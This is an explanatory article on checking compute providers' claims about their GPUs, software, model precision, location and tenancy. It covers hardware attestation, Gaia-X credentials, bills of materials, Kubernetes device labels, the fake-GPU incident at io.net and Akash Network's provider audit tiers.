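# Verifying compute providers' claims about their hardware and software

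## What compute providers declare and what checking it involves

A compute provider is a company or person that rents out machines or access to models running on them. For AI work, the important part of the machine is the accelerator, a chip for the arithmetic of neural networks, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU). Customers almost never see the machine they pay for. They get a login or a web address and a declaration, which is the provider's own statement about its hardware, software, location or configuration.

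Checking a declaration from outside is hard. Alpay and Alpay (2026) explain in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* that tenants usually get a model name, a region and a price from the provider, but cannot read the chip's serial number or firmware state from inside a rented job. Some data-centre GPUs can produce a report signed with a key from the chip's maker, but many rented cards don't offer this to ordinary tenants. People who buy a model's answers without renting a machine can inspect even less. Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2025) noted in *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* that these buyers could not verify which hardware served them.

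### Who controls which layer

Large general-purpose clouds such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud run their own machines and control them down to the firmware. Specialised GPU clouds, or "neoclouds", such as CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius, mostly rent out accelerators. Converge Digest's *Defining the NeoCloud Era* places them between the large clouds and colocation companies, which rent out floor space and power. A neocloud may therefore own every GPU in a building that belongs to another company.

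On a marketplace where small owners rent out their GPUs, such as Vast.ai, the owner controls the hardware and the low-level software, and the marketplace controls the listing. A reseller may control only the contract and the price. Nanos, Nishball and Shen (2025) tracked 209 providers for *ClusterMAX™ 2.0*, a rating of GPU clouds, and looked up who owned the public IP addresses of the machines they rented. In numerous tests of smaller providers, the address belonged to Oracle, CoreWeave or AWS. A provider that resells another company's machines can only repeat what that company declared about them.

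Sellers of model access charge for a model's output and choose how to run the model. Some pass requests on to another company. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied 17 unofficial services that use their own credentials to sell access to models such as GPT-5 and don't document where requests go. Individuals with no transparent identity ran 15 of the 17.

The layers themselves, from the bottom up, are these:

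| Layer | What it is | Who usually chooses it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accelerator | The chip that does the arithmetic, with its own memory | Owner of the machine |
| Firmware | Small programs stored on the chip and the server's circuit boards, which start before anything else | Owner of the machine, from the makers' releases |
| Driver | Software that passes work from the operating system to the accelerator | Provider at first; a customer with a whole machine can often replace it |
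| Operating system | The program, usually Linux, that manages processor, memory, disks and network | As for the driver |
| Container | A package that holds a program and the libraries it needs | Whoever deploys the model |
| Inference engine | The program that runs a trained model and answers requests, such as vLLM or SGLang | Whoever deploys the model |
| Numeric precision | The format of the model's numbers: BF16 takes 16 bits for each, INT4 takes four | Whoever deploys the model |
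| Model | The trained weights | Whoever deploys the model, from what developers offer |

"Whoever deploys the model" is the customer when the customer rents a machine, and the provider when the customer buys model access. The middle rows of the table also depend on the kind of machine rented. Nanos and colleagues report that CoreWeave and Oracle favour bare metal, where the customer gets the physical computer, while Nebius and Crusoe rent out lightweight virtual machines. A virtual machine runs on a hypervisor, a program run by the provider that controls which hardware is visible to the customer's operating system.

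Software generally learns about hardware by querying the layer beneath it. A command that displays "H200" shows what the driver returned, and whoever controls the driver or the hypervisor can change that. Any check has to end at a root of trust, a component or key that people must trust because nothing beneath it can be used to check it.

### A sample declaration and the claims inside it

An invented but ordinary declaration might read:

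> Eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs, driver 580.95.05. vLLM serving Llama 3.1 405B in BF16. Site: Sofia, Bulgaria. No other tenants.

The parts of such a statement constrain one another. Llama 3.1 405B is an open-weight model, meaning its developer has published the trained weights. Its 405 billion weights take up 810 gigabytes in BF16, at two bytes each. The model fits on eight H200s, which have 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total, but not on eight H100s, the older and cheaper card, which have 640. A provider with only eight H100s would have to add machines or cut the precision to eight bits, so a false claim about the chip could easily lead to a false claim about the precision.

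Even so, the declaration contains six separate claims, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

The claim that a chip is genuine is about who made it. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, warns in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) that counterfeit components can enter through complex supply chains. The claim that a chip is the advertised model is separate, because a provider can bill for an H200 and supply a genuine NVIDIA A100. Even an accurate model name doesn't fully specify the hardware. Sarı (2026) points out in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* that listings under the name "A100" include cards with 40 and with 80 gigabytes of memory, and that cards with the same name can differ in how they connect to the rest of the machine.

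If a provider promises eight cards, all eight must be present and working at the same time, and testing one doesn't show whether the other seven are. With large orders, customers often can't be sure the machines exist yet. Nanos and colleagues kept a category for services they could not verify, including some that had not launched even though their marketing suggested they had. Elon Musk, looking for capacity to rent in December 2026, wanted only GB300 systems "actually online right now", according to IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*.

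Providers also claim to be running the named software, which covers everything in the table from the firmware to the model. Small differences in this software can change the output. Zhang, Foerster and colleagues give a toy example in which a computer adds 100.4, 0.4 and 0.5, rounding to a whole number after each step. The answer is 102 in one order and 101 in another. Real hardware and software round far more finely, but they also differ in the order in which they add numbers. A different or badly configured model is a much bigger change. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues measured an accuracy of 83.82% for Gemini-2.5-flash through Google's own service and about 37% through each of three unofficial services.

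Location is independent of all this, since an H200 does the same arithmetic in Sofia as in Singapore. Evidence about the place has to come from somewhere other than the model's answers. (One of the machines that Alpay and Alpay rented had Sofia as its declared site, and their attempt to check that appears in a later section.)

The last claim is that nobody else is using the machine. The other claims can all be true even if two tenants share it. Sharing matters for both speed and secrecy. Alpay and Alpay note that tenants on the same hardware disturb one another's timings, and that researchers have used this interference to build communication channels between tenants.

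All six claims also apply only to a particular time. A provider can move a job to another accelerator after the customer has finished checking, and a seller of model access can swap the model between requests.

### Who relies on declarations, and why they can be wrong

Whoever acts on a claim is the relying party, usually a paying customer. It can also be a marketplace that sorts providers by what they declare, or a scientist. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found the 17 unofficial services they studied in the code behind 187 research papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Regulators also rely on declarations as they begin to treat compute providers as intermediaries for applying rules to the users of AI chips.

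The most obvious reason to misstate hardware is to charge more for it. In early November 2026, according to Sarı, the median on-demand price for an hour of one GPU was $1.94 for an A100, $3.92 for an H100 and $4.61 for an H200. A provider who billed for eight H200s at the median price but supplied eight A100s would overcharge the customer by about $15,400 over a 30-day month. Supplying H100s instead would bring the overcharge down to about $4,000, but the substitution would be harder to notice. A low price would not reveal the substitution either, because H200 listings ranged from $2.09 to $13.78 an hour, though their configurations differed.

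Scarcity adds to the temptation, because a provider who has sold out of the card a customer ordered has a motive to substitute another. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported in autumn 2026 that H200 rents had risen 160% since January. In Sarı's catalogue, only 30% of H100 listings and 15% of listings for the newer B200 had confirmed availability, though this is only a rough guide to how many chips were free. Some marketplaces also reward owners for the capacity they list, which makes it profitable to list machines that do not exist, as people did with fake GPUs on io.net.

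Sellers can also have a price motive to misstate the software they run. OpenRouter's *Provider Routing* describes how the service, which forwards requests to many sellers of model access, lets customers filter sellers by precision, with tags from "int4" to "fp32" and one for "unknown". By default, it ranks sellers by price. If the tags are self-declared, a seller who ran a model in four bits under a "bf16" tag would have lower costs, could quote a lower price, and would then get more of the traffic. The programmer Simon Willison concluded that even knowing a hosted model's precision may not be enough to predict how well it performs.

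Location rules give compute providers a motive for false claims that is unrelated to the customer's money. In November 2026 BIS, the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, issued a rule on remote access to advanced American chips through data centres in third countries (BIS 2026). According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule requires a licence for chips bound for a data centre that will give companies headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, more than a set total of computing power. The threshold is the equivalent of about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The eight cards in Sofia would be about 1% of that. But the capacity of linked data centres is added together, so an operator near the threshold has a reason to understate how many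 chips it has and whom they serve.

Many wrong declarations are probably honest mistakes. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* recounts how Moonshot AI, the developer of the open-weight Kimi models, investigated complaints about odd scores and traced a significant portion of them to wrong decoding parameters, the settings that control how a model picks its next word. Moonshot later tested other companies' versions of its models against its own service and found widespread differences. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found that 11 of the 24 model endpoints they tested failed a check of the model's identity, but they say this does not establish what the operators intended. A mismatch is a reason to ask the provider for an explanation, since the cause may be a typo in a configuration file.

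### Hashes, signatures, certificates and nonces

Most of the stronger checks use four tools from cryptography.

A hash is a short string that a fixed procedure computes from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different one, and the procedure is designed to make it impractical to find two files with the same hash. Someone who knows the hash of the genuine 580.95.05 driver can therefore check whether a copy is identical without comparing the files line by line. A matching hash doesn't show whether the driver is any good, and the Trusted Computing Group argues that a software hash is meaningful only when tied to something like an audit of the code.

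A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. The owner uses the private key to compute a signature from a message, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature was made with that private key and that the message has not changed since.

A certificate is a signed statement that a certain public key belongs to a certain company or device. The issuer signs it with their own key, which usually has a certificate too, so the certificates form a chain. For example, a chip's certificate might be signed with a factory key, and the factory key's certificate with the chip maker's main key. The person checking follows the chain up until they reach a key they already trust.

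A nonce is a random number used only once. Without one, a provider could record a valid signed answer and send it again later from a different machine. So the person checking sends a fresh nonce with each request and accepts only a signed answer that includes it. This shows that the answer is new, but it does not rule out a relay, in which the machine under test passes the request to another machine and returns that machine's answer as its own.

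### Kinds of evidence

The weakest evidence for the Sofia declaration is the bare statement, a line on a web page that the provider can edit tomorrow.

Signing the statement lets the customer prove who made it and that the wording has not changed, which is useful in a contract dispute. It does not show that the statement is true. A provider with eight A100s in another country can sign the Sofia declaration as easily as an honest provider can.

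A statement from another party, such as an auditor or a rating firm, is better evidence if that party did its own checks, and how much better depends on what it checked and for how long. Nanos and colleagues sent providers their criteria before testing for about five days. Some providers installed Slurm, a standard program for scheduling jobs on a cluster, for the first time about a week before handing over the machines. A rating made that way is good evidence about the week of the test but weaker evidence about what customers got in the month before.

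In hardware attestation, the evidence comes from the machine instead of the provider. It is a statement about the machine's state, signed with a key held in its chips. According to the Trusted Computing Group, the maker builds a unique key pair into the device and issues a certificate for it, and the device signs claims about itself. A verifier then checks those claims against a policy and reports the result to the relying party. To forge the evidence, a provider would have to extract the key or find a flaw in the chip. The relying party still has to trust the maker, and that trust is harder to justify when the maker is also the cloud operator, as is increasingly common. The evidence covers only what the chip can record about itself, which does not include its location. Attestation also doesn't improve security unless someone acts on the verifier's findings.

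In a direct test, the relying party measures something itself, such as the speed of a calculation or the delay of a network signal. The test requires no signature from the provider or the chip maker, and it can work on cards without attestation. But the results are statistical, and a provider who knows the test can prepare for it. In the ClusterMAX study, some providers scored very well on a standard internet speed test but did badly on real downloads. Nanos and colleagues suspected that these providers were managing traffic to suit the test.

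Neither direct tests nor hardware attestation is always the stronger evidence. Alpay and Alpay, whose own method is a direct test, call attestation stronger wherever the hardware supports it. But a GPU's attestation does not address a location claim such as "Sofia", so measuring network delay may still be better evidence for that claim.

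## Standard formats for describing hardware and software

The Sofia declaration is easy for a person to read but hard for a program to process. One provider writes "H200", another writes "Hopper 141GB" and a third writes "latest NVIDIA GPUs", so a customer comparing two hundred offers has to read them all. The usual remedy is a schema, a list of named fields with rules for what each may contain. Gaia-X, a Brussels association that runs no cloud of its own, publishes common rules and software for describing cloud services. It has a schema and a procedure for signing and checking the completed forms.

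### One offering's route through Gaia-X

*Demystifying Gaia-X Credentials* (Hentsch and Strunk, 2024) follows a fictional provider through the whole procedure. Hentsch and Strunk wrote it for Sovereign Cloud Stack, an open-source cloud software project, and used the Tagus release of the Gaia-X rules. The next release, Loire, packages signatures differently and is not compatible with Tagus, according to the Eclipse Foundation's *Integration of the Gaia-X Loire Release*, but the provider still goes through much the same steps.

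To establish its identity, the provider first needs a key pair, a certificate for the public key from an issuer that Gaia-X accepts, and a file on its website from which anyone can fetch the public key. It then sends its VAT number, or another official company number, to a notary service at the Gaia-X Digital Clearing House, a network of approved operators who run the checking software. In Hentsch and Strunk's example, the notary service looks the number up in the EU's VAT database. The service returns a statement signed with its own key, while the provider signs nearly everything else itself.

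Each signed statement is a verifiable credential, a format defined by the World Wide Web Consortium, the web's main standards body. A credential names its issuer and subject, contains claims about the subject, and has a signature covering the whole text. It is called verifiable because the signature can be checked, even though the claims may be false.

The provider writes one credential about the company, one accepting the Gaia-X terms and conditions, and one about the service it offers. Under Tagus, a service offering had four mandatory fields, none of them about hardware: who provides it, the terms that apply, the policy on access and use, and how customers can export their data.

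The offering refers to separate descriptions for hardware details. Gaia-X's *Server Flavor*, which describes a server that customers can rent, requires the processor, memory and boot disk but not the GPU. Gaia-X's *GPU* has optional fields for the GPU's vendor, generation, memory, number of processing units and connections to other GPUs. Other optional fields record whether a virtual machine gets the physical card directly ("passthrough") and how far the provider oversubscribes the card, which means promising customers more capacity than it has.

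Part of the credential for the Sofia machine might look like the simplified fragment below, which omits the signature and the mandatory fields for processor, memory and disk.

```
{
  "type": ["VerifiableCredential", "gx:ServerFlavor"],
  "issuer": "did:web:provider.example",
  "validFrom": "2026-12-01T00:00:00Z",
  "credentialSubject": {
    "name": "8x NVIDIA H200, driver 580.95.05",
    "gpu": {
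      "vendor": "NVIDIA",
      "generation": "Hopper",
      "gpuMemory": "141 GB",
      "gpuPassthrough": true
    }
  }
}
```

The schema has no field for the model name "H200". "Hopper" is NVIDIA's name for a generation that includes both the H100 and the H200, so only the memory size distinguishes them here (the H100s in the earlier example have 80 gigabytes each). The schema also has no field for the number of cards or the driver version, so the fragment puts both in the free-text name, where a program searching for eight-card machines would probably miss them. Without serial numbers, the fragment describes a type of server that customers can order, not eight particular cards.

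The provider now bundles the credentials into a "verifiable presentation" and submits it to the compliance service. According to Gaia-X, the service compares the bundle with the schema, runs other consistency checks, and returns its own credential with a Gaia-X signature. The schema's rules are written in SHACL, a language for specifying what a data record must contain. They can require exactly one processor description, for example, or allow only "true" or "false" for passthrough. Under one consistency rule, from Gaia-X's *Service & Subclasses*, the provider should sign the offering and the company description with keys from the same chain. Hentsch and Strunk found that if someone tampers with a signature, the service rejects the bundle and returns an error message.

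The returned credential lists the submitted credentials by identifier and hash. A customer can recompute the hashes to confirm that the provider is showing the same text that the service checked.

T-Systems' *Gaia-X Compliance meets Open Telekom Cloud* describes how the German IT company put a single storage service through the Gaia-X compliance procedure, which required more than 30 credentials. The compliance service then checked 40 criteria, some involving thousands of individual comparisons, in about ten seconds.

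### What a passed check establishes

A ten-second check is long enough to compare a lot of text but too short to inspect a data centre. According to Hentsch and Strunk, the Tagus version of the service looked for other credentials only inside the submitted bundle and did not follow links to them, so the provider had to include them all.

Gaia-X acknowledges these limits. Following the international standard ISO/IEC 17000, its rules define "validation" as confirming that a claim is plausible for a specific use, and "verification" as confirming with objective evidence that the claim is true. The compliance service only validates declarations. According to Gaia-X's *Criteria assessment methods*, assessing a declaration consists of checking that the required information is present. The clearing house does not verify the content, and the provider is responsible for its accuracy.

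So a provider with eight A100s could fill in the fragment above, sign it and pass. It would then have a credential with a genuine Gaia-X signature for a false description, and a customer who took "compliant" to mean that someone had inspected the GPUs would be misled.

A passed check establishes that the notary found the company's number in an official register, that the text is the one the company signed, that the mandatory fields are present with the right kinds of value, and that the statements refer to one another consistently. This makes offers easier to compare. T-Systems warns providers that signing and sharing a credential makes them legally liable for its contents, and Gaia-X says it will mark a provider's certificate or key as untrusted if it learns of inaccurate statements that break its rules. But somebody has to discover the inaccuracy first, and the schema check doesn't help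 with that.

Better consistency rules could catch some false declarations. InfoQ (2026) reported that Danube, the release after Loire, lets organisations add their own rules to the automatic checks. A group of AI customers could presumably use this to make the GPU fields mandatory, or to require that a model's weights fit into the declared memory. If a provider had only eight H100s and claimed to run Llama 3.1 405B on them in BF16, the second rule would catch the false claim unless the provider also lied about its GPUs.

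Gaia-X gives a reseller's offering the lowest compliance level among the listed services it depends on. For the basic level, though, a provider of a generic service doesn't have to declare the underlying cloud services, so the assigned level depends partly on what the reseller chooses to disclose.

### The rule that applied "for the time being"

An earlier version of the Gaia-X rules relied more on the provider's word. For some requirements, the rules defined no specific field and no separate way to verify the answer. For these, Gaia-X's *Service & Subclasses* accepted, "for the time being", a self-signed credential in which the provider named the requirement and stated "true" or "false".

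Gaia-X has since replaced the rulebook that contained this wording. The *Changelog* (2026) records that in April 2024 Gaia-X merged the Trust Framework and its companion document on labels into a new document and declared the old ones obsolete. The newer rules generally require more than a yes-or-no answer. For instance, for the requirement that providers offer customers a documented contract, the October 2025 version (Gaia-X, 2025) accepted either a pointer to the contract or just a contact form, but the May 2026 version requires a working link to the contract.

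Gaia-X also awards labels at three levels, and at the higher ones some requirements call for certification by an outside body. Under the 2025 and 2026 versions, a declaration is still enough for these requirements, but only while Gaia-X lists fewer than two recognised standards for the requirement in question. The 2026 version adds that a standard no longer counts if the organisation behind it has closed and nobody can certify against it any more, so a requirement can revert from certification to declaration.

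In May 2026, Gaia-X also suspended its requirement that providers at the two upper levels use a notary to turn their certificates into credentials. Until there are at least three independent notaries on the market, providers can submit proof of their certificates themselves.

Full certification would not verify the Sofia declaration either. The requirements for cloud services cover contracts, data protection, cybersecurity, portability, European control and sustainability, so an assessor could assess all of them without checking whether a card was an H200.

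### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials is a list of the components in a program, usually with the version, supplier and hash of each. The two main formats are SPDX, hosted by the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the software security non-profit OWASP. Companies use these lists mainly to check whether a product contains a component with a known security flaw or an unsuitable licence.

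Both formats can record things that Gaia-X's GPU description cannot. CycloneDX has component types for devices, firmware, device drivers, operating systems, containers and machine-learning models, and SPDX 3.0 has similar categories. A provider could list the eight H200s as separate devices, which would make the document a hardware bill of materials as well, and add driver 580.95.05, the exact vLLM release and the Llama weights.

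The hashes are probably the most useful part. A customer who rents the whole machine can hash the installed driver files and compare them with the list or, better, with files downloaded from NVIDIA. Customers who only buy access to the model can't do this check because they can't access the driver files.

However, a bill of materials normally describes a product as its maker built it, and the machine may be running something else. For example, a hash can distinguish the BF16 version of Llama 3.1 405B from a four-bit version, because they are different files. But vLLM can convert BF16 weights to eight bits as it loads them, so the file on disk would match the bill of materials while the model ran at a lower precision than the provider declared.

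Providers can also combine the formats. Gaia-X requires a hash for any external document that a credential refers to. If a provider links a credential to its bill of materials, a customer can therefore tell whether someone has edited the bill since the provider signed the credential.

### How Kubernetes clusters describe accelerators

Kubernetes is an open-source program that distributes containers across a group of machines, called a cluster. To send a job to a machine with the right chip, it needs a record of what each machine, or "node", contains. Much of this information is already in a standard form before a provider declares it to customers.

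The older method uses node labels, short pairs of a name and a value. NVIDIA's *Install the Node Feature Discovery (NFD) Operator* describes how a program called Node Feature Discovery labels a node using the vendor number that each device reports (0x10de is one of NVIDIA's). A second program adds details, and the sample output in NVIDIA's *GPU Feature Discovery* has labels for the product ("A100-SXM4-40GB"), the number of GPUs, their memory and the driver version. On the Sofia machine, these labels would give the card's name, the number of GPUs (eight) and the driver version (580.95.05).

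Label names depend on the vendor. NVIDIA's label for the number of cards is "nvidia.com/gpu.count", while Intel's *Labels from NFD rules* uses "gpu.intel.com/device.count". A program that compares NVIDIA clusters with Intel clusters has to support both sets of names.

Dynamic Resource Allocation, a newer method, gives each device its own record. A program from the device's vendor publishes the records in lists called ResourceSlices. Users describe what they need in a ResourceClaim, and Kubernetes finds a matching device. The NVIDIA example in Kubernetes' *ResourceSlice device attributes* includes the chip's architecture, its driver version and an identifier for the individual card. It also distinguishes a full physical GPU from a slice of one, which is relevant to whether anyone else is using the card.

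Kubernetes has begun to standardise some device attributes across vendors, such as numaNode, which records the part of a server's memory and processors that a device is closest to. Vendors are only "encouraged" to publish these attributes, according to Kubernetes' *Standard Device Attributes for Dynamic Resource Allocation*. heise online's *CNCF Standardizes AI Infrastructure with New Kubernetes Program* (2025) reports that a conformance programme for AI platforms now requires Dynamic Resource Allocation, so the method should become common.

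These formats are meant for placing jobs inside a cluster, not for convincing an outsider. The labels are unsigned, and an administrator can change one with a single command.

### Which facts have a standard field

No single format has a dedicated field for every fact in the Sofia declaration:

| Declared fact | Gaia-X | SPDX or CycloneDX | Kubernetes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NVIDIA H200 | Vendor, generation and memory, but no field for the model name | Yes, as a device | Yes |
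| Eight cards | No field in the GPU or server description | Yes, as eight entries | Yes |
| Driver 580.95.05 | No field in the GPU or server description | Yes, with a hash | Yes |
| vLLM | Yes, as software or a container image | Yes, with a hash | Only the name of the container image |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes, as a "virtual resource" | Yes, with a hash | No |
| BF16 | No | No | No |
| Sofia, Bulgaria | Yes, as the data centre's location | No | A region label, with text the operator chooses |
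| No other tenants | Partly, through passthrough and oversubscription | No | Partly, by distinguishing whole GPUs from slices |

BF16 precision is the only fact with no dedicated field in any of these formats. A provider can put it in a description or a custom property, but each provider may write it differently. OpenRouter's precision tags provide a dedicated field, but only for sellers on its service and in its own vocabulary.

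The Gaia-X entry for vLLM covers the software in general. A provider can describe a container image or a piece of software as a resource, and an older Gaia-X schema lists an AI model as an example of a virtual resource. Such a description records which model the provider claims to offer, but it doesn't connect that model to the process that answers a customer's requests.

Some fields can direct a customer to better evidence than the provider's signature. A server description in Gaia-X can include a section on confidential computing, meaning hardware that protects a customer's data while the machine is processing it. A provider that fills in this section must name the technology and may add the address of an attestation service, which a customer could use to request hardware attestation. Listing an address doesn't show that the service works or that anyone has used it.

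### Typed values and collected values

People make mistakes when they fill in forms. Akash, a marketplace for computing power, lets providers describe their machines with attributes that customers can search. Murty (2024), in *Standard Provider Attributes*, a draft proposal for the marketplace, complains that providers set these by hand, which leads to inconsistent names and errors. The practice also relies on providers not to fake attributes deliberately. Murty proposes an inventory service that would run on the provider's system, read what the hardware can do and set most attributes automatically. Only a few would remain for providers to type, and none of those would be core capabilities that customers rely on. (Akash's separate scheme for verifying providers belongs with the registries in the next section.)

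Sovereign Cloud Stack has a tool that does something similar for Gaia-X. According to the *Gx-Credential Generator* documentation, the tool logs in to a cloud as an ordinary customer and reads information from OpenStack, a widely used program for running clouds, or from Kubernetes. This can include which virtual machine images are available and which version of Kubernetes a cluster runs.

Some mandatory values, such as an image's copyright owner and licence, are not in the system. The tool takes these from a configuration file that the provider can edit, and changing a default value changes the description of every resource of that kind. An automatically generated credential may therefore contain both typed values and values collected from the system, and a customer needs to know which are which.

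Collected values can also be wrong by accident. Cloudera, a data software company, lists a known problem in its container service where automatic labeling covers only the last GPU on a node with several. On an eight-GPU machine, that could leave seven GPUs out of the description.

Automatic collection should remove most typing errors and out-of-date entries. It does much less to prevent deliberate false claims, because Murty's inventory service would run on a machine that the provider controls. A dishonest provider would have to alter the driver instead of typing "H200" into a form. This takes more skill, but someone who runs a data centre would have little trouble doing it.

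Customers can partly check a provider's published credential themselves, because the Sovereign Cloud Stack tool needs only an ordinary account. A customer could run the tool and compare its output with the credential. This would expose a credential that the provider hadn't updated after changing its machines. But if the provider had altered the driver or the cloud software to report the wrong card, the customer's run would collect the same false value.

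## Registries and marketplaces that list providers

A registry is a list of providers or machines with recorded facts about each. Marketplaces for computing power keep registries so customers can search by GPU model or country. Rewarding listed capacity can lead people to fill a registry with fake entries, as happened in April 2024 at io.net, a marketplace where people rent out their GPUs.

### The fake GPUs on io.net

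io.net had a rewards programme for suppliers, and people expected it to hand out a new crypto token. The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem* reported that about 1.8 million fake GPUs tried to connect in a sudden spike. Ahmad Shadid, then the chief executive, called this a Sybil attack, in which one person poses as many participants. The 1.8 million were attempts to connect, so the number of fakes that got onto the list was presumably smaller.

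Protos' *Solana project CEO says 'sybil attackers' gamed metric hoping for airdrop* describes how the count of machines on io.net's network shrank. Reports had put it at over half a million nodes, or connected machines. After running tests, io.net counted 120,000 "verified" nodes, but people had gamed that number too. Shadid, the company's CEO, finally settled on about 12,000 GPUs that were real and active, a tenth of the "verified" count.

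In a separate incident on 25 April, someone used leaked user IDs to alter device records, and fake nodes appeared on io.net's explorer, the public page that shows connected devices. Preventing this requires ordinary database security to control who can write to the records. A better GPU test would not have prevented it, because entries written directly to the records bypass the test.

The fake GPUs got into io.net's registry because it had accepted a connection and the machine's own description as proof of the hardware. IO Content Hub's *Token and Reward Related News*, a set of community notes and so a weak source, says that the team caught some fake machines by sending them heavy jobs, which failed because the machines had no processing power to run them. io.net could hardly have listed such machines if it had made them do some work first.

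After the incidents, io.net's dashboard began to show connected and verified devices as separate totals, according to Cryptonews' *Io.net CEO Details Recent Sybil Attack and New Security Measures*. Devices now have to solve a computing puzzle every hour, which a later section explains. Each device's status appears as an icon, which is blue for verified, grey for awaiting verification and red for failed, according to io.net's *Proof of Work*. A device must pass before customers can hire it, and new devices also have a 12-hour wait, according to *Device Onboarding*. In November 2024, io.net announced an additional check of each GPU's specifications, which it said could detect rerouting to another machine (Invezz, *io.net partners with NovaNet to launch zero knowledge proofs for GPU ID*, 2024).

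The public count is therefore much better supported than it was. But according to io.net's *Workers*, the puzzle behind the label never runs on a rented machine, though a separate uptime check can, so a customer halfway through a month's rental is relying on a puzzle the machine solved before the rental began.

Owners still have a reason to list machines that nobody wants to hire. A device must pass both the puzzle and the uptime check to earn a reward, but the published score depends mostly on the type and number of processors. Being hired adds very little to the score, though io.net says it may increase that weight.

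### Akash's attributes and the auditors who sign them

Akash runs a reverse auction for computing power. A customer posts an order, providers bid to fill it, and a blockchain records the orders, bids and leases. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers copy and check, so nobody can quietly change an old entry. This makes it good for recording who declared what and when, but those declarations can still be false.

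Providers type their attributes into a configuration file as pairs of a name and a value. Following the format in Akash Network's *Provider Attributes*, part of the Sofia declaration would look like this:

```
- key: country
  value: BG
- key: city
  value: SOF
- key: capabilities/gpu/vendor/nvidia/model/h200
  value: "true"
```

Providers on Akash Network could originally use any strings for an attribute's name and value, provided that the customer's order used the same ones. Akash now publishes standard names, and a provider with an unlisted GPU model has to submit it for approval, which typically takes one to three business days. Approval adds the model's name to the list, and any provider can then claim to have that model by setting the attribute to "true". Akash's older documentation said that no governance was available to ensure that declared attributes were valid.

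Akash Network's first remedy was to have auditors countersign providers' attributes. Under *Trusted Providers* (AEP-9, 2020), completed in February 2021, an auditor publishes a signed list of providers and their attributes on the blockchain. In an order, the customer names an auditor's public key and the required attributes, and only providers for whom that auditor has signed those attributes can bid in the auction. A customer can name several auditors and accept a signature from any of them or require signatures from all.

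Anyone can become an auditor without permission. The idea came from the "web of trust" used for encrypted email, in which people vouch for one another's keys and each person decides whom to trust.

In the Akash forum thread *Provider: How do I get audited attributes?*, someone told a provider that audited attributes were "arbitrary" because anyone could assign any attribute to any provider for any reason. At the time, Akash signed attributes only for its own machines, and there were no independent auditors.

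This is less of a problem for customers who choose their auditor carefully, because a worthless signature from a stranger has no effect on an order that names a different auditor. But the customer has to know which auditors do real checks, and the blockchain records only that they signed. The older documentation wrongly claims that naming an auditor removes the danger of false attributes, then correctly says that no process exists to ensure that a third-party auditor's checks were accurate.

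Auditors appeared later. Akash Network introduced one called Moultrie Audits, which offered bronze, silver and gold levels. For a while, providers who wanted Akash's own signature had to contact one developer on the chat service Discord.

Akash Network's current procedure, described in *Provider Audit*, is more systematic. Providers need at least 64 processor cores, 128 gibibytes of memory and 500 megabits per second in each direction, though owners of small GPU machines can join a separate programme. Each provider publishes its attributes, then rents its own machine through a second account to run a set of benchmarks, which often takes about an hour. Once every test has passed, the provider sends the results page to a reviewer, who compares the results with the attributes and the live inventory.

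A provider who listed the wrong memory size by mistake would probably fail this audit. Catching a dishonest provider is harder, because the provider decides when the benchmarks run and knows they are part of an audit. The published steps also include no location test, although every provider must state a country and city.

### Five proposed tiers

In April 2026, Akash Network's developers drafted a replacement, AEP-86, which would also supersede *Continuous Provider Audits* (Murty, 2024), an earlier draft for periodic testing. According to AEP-86, the existing system is binary, does not scale and gives customers no information about how deeply anyone has checked a provider. AEP-86 proposes five levels, with Level 0 the highest, and each level includes the requirements of those below it.

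| Level | Trust statement | What it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4, Permissionless | "This provider is registered on the network." | Registration and a server that responds |
| 3, Identified | "The provider runs verified software, and we know who operates it." | An officially signed release of Akash's provider software; a known operator; a contact who answers critical reports within 72 hours; a self-declared location |
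| 2, Verified | "The infrastructure delivers what it promises, and it is where it claims to be." | Automated tests of processors, memory, GPU memory, storage and network; a location check from the internet address and network delays; a bond; 30 days on the network; daily inventory hashes |
| 1, Established | "This provider is reliably available and consistently performs." | 90 days with at least 99% uptime; at least 98% of leases not cut short by the provider; repeated benchmarks, some while customers are using the machines; tests that tenants cannot reach one another's data; a larger bond |
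| 0, Trusted | "This provider is externally audited and offers maximum assurance." | An on-site audit of the data centre; 180 days at Level 1 or better; a published service commitment; the largest bond |

The checks don't fully support some of these statements. Level 2 tests "It is where it claims to be" using internet addresses and network delays, and a visit to the building isn't required until Level 0. The Level 2 test of "what it promises" measures quantities such as GPU memory, but memory alone can't distinguish an A100 from an H100, since both come with 80 gigabytes. Elsewhere the draft says Level 2 includes performance benchmarks, but the Level 2 requirements mention only network benchmarks, and GPU benchmarks first appear at Level 1.

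Hardware attestation is not required at any level. An auditor can record it as a separate "capability flag", so a provider could reach Level 0 without a single signed report from a chip. The draft's reason is that not every provider has hardware that supports it. Customers who want it can ask for the flag as well as a level. (Registries that record the identities of individual chips are a different idea, covered in a later section.)

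### Inventory hashes and expiry dates

AEP-86 keeps Murty's idea of an automatic inventory, which would list the processors, GPUs, memory and storage, how much of each is in use, and which version of Akash's software is running. The provider would post a hash of this inventory on the blockchain at least every 24 hours. A provider that missed the deadline could not win orders that require Level 2 or above until it posted a new hash.

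The hash commits the provider to one version of the inventory. An auditor can request the full inventory and check that it matches the hash, which would expose a provider who showed different lists to different people. If somebody later discovers false entries, the old hashes help show when they first appeared. Auditors can also compare inventories with leases. Free capacity should fall when a customer rents a machine, and if it doesn't, the provider may be selling the same GPU twice. An auditor can get a fresh, signed inventory at any time by sending a nonce.

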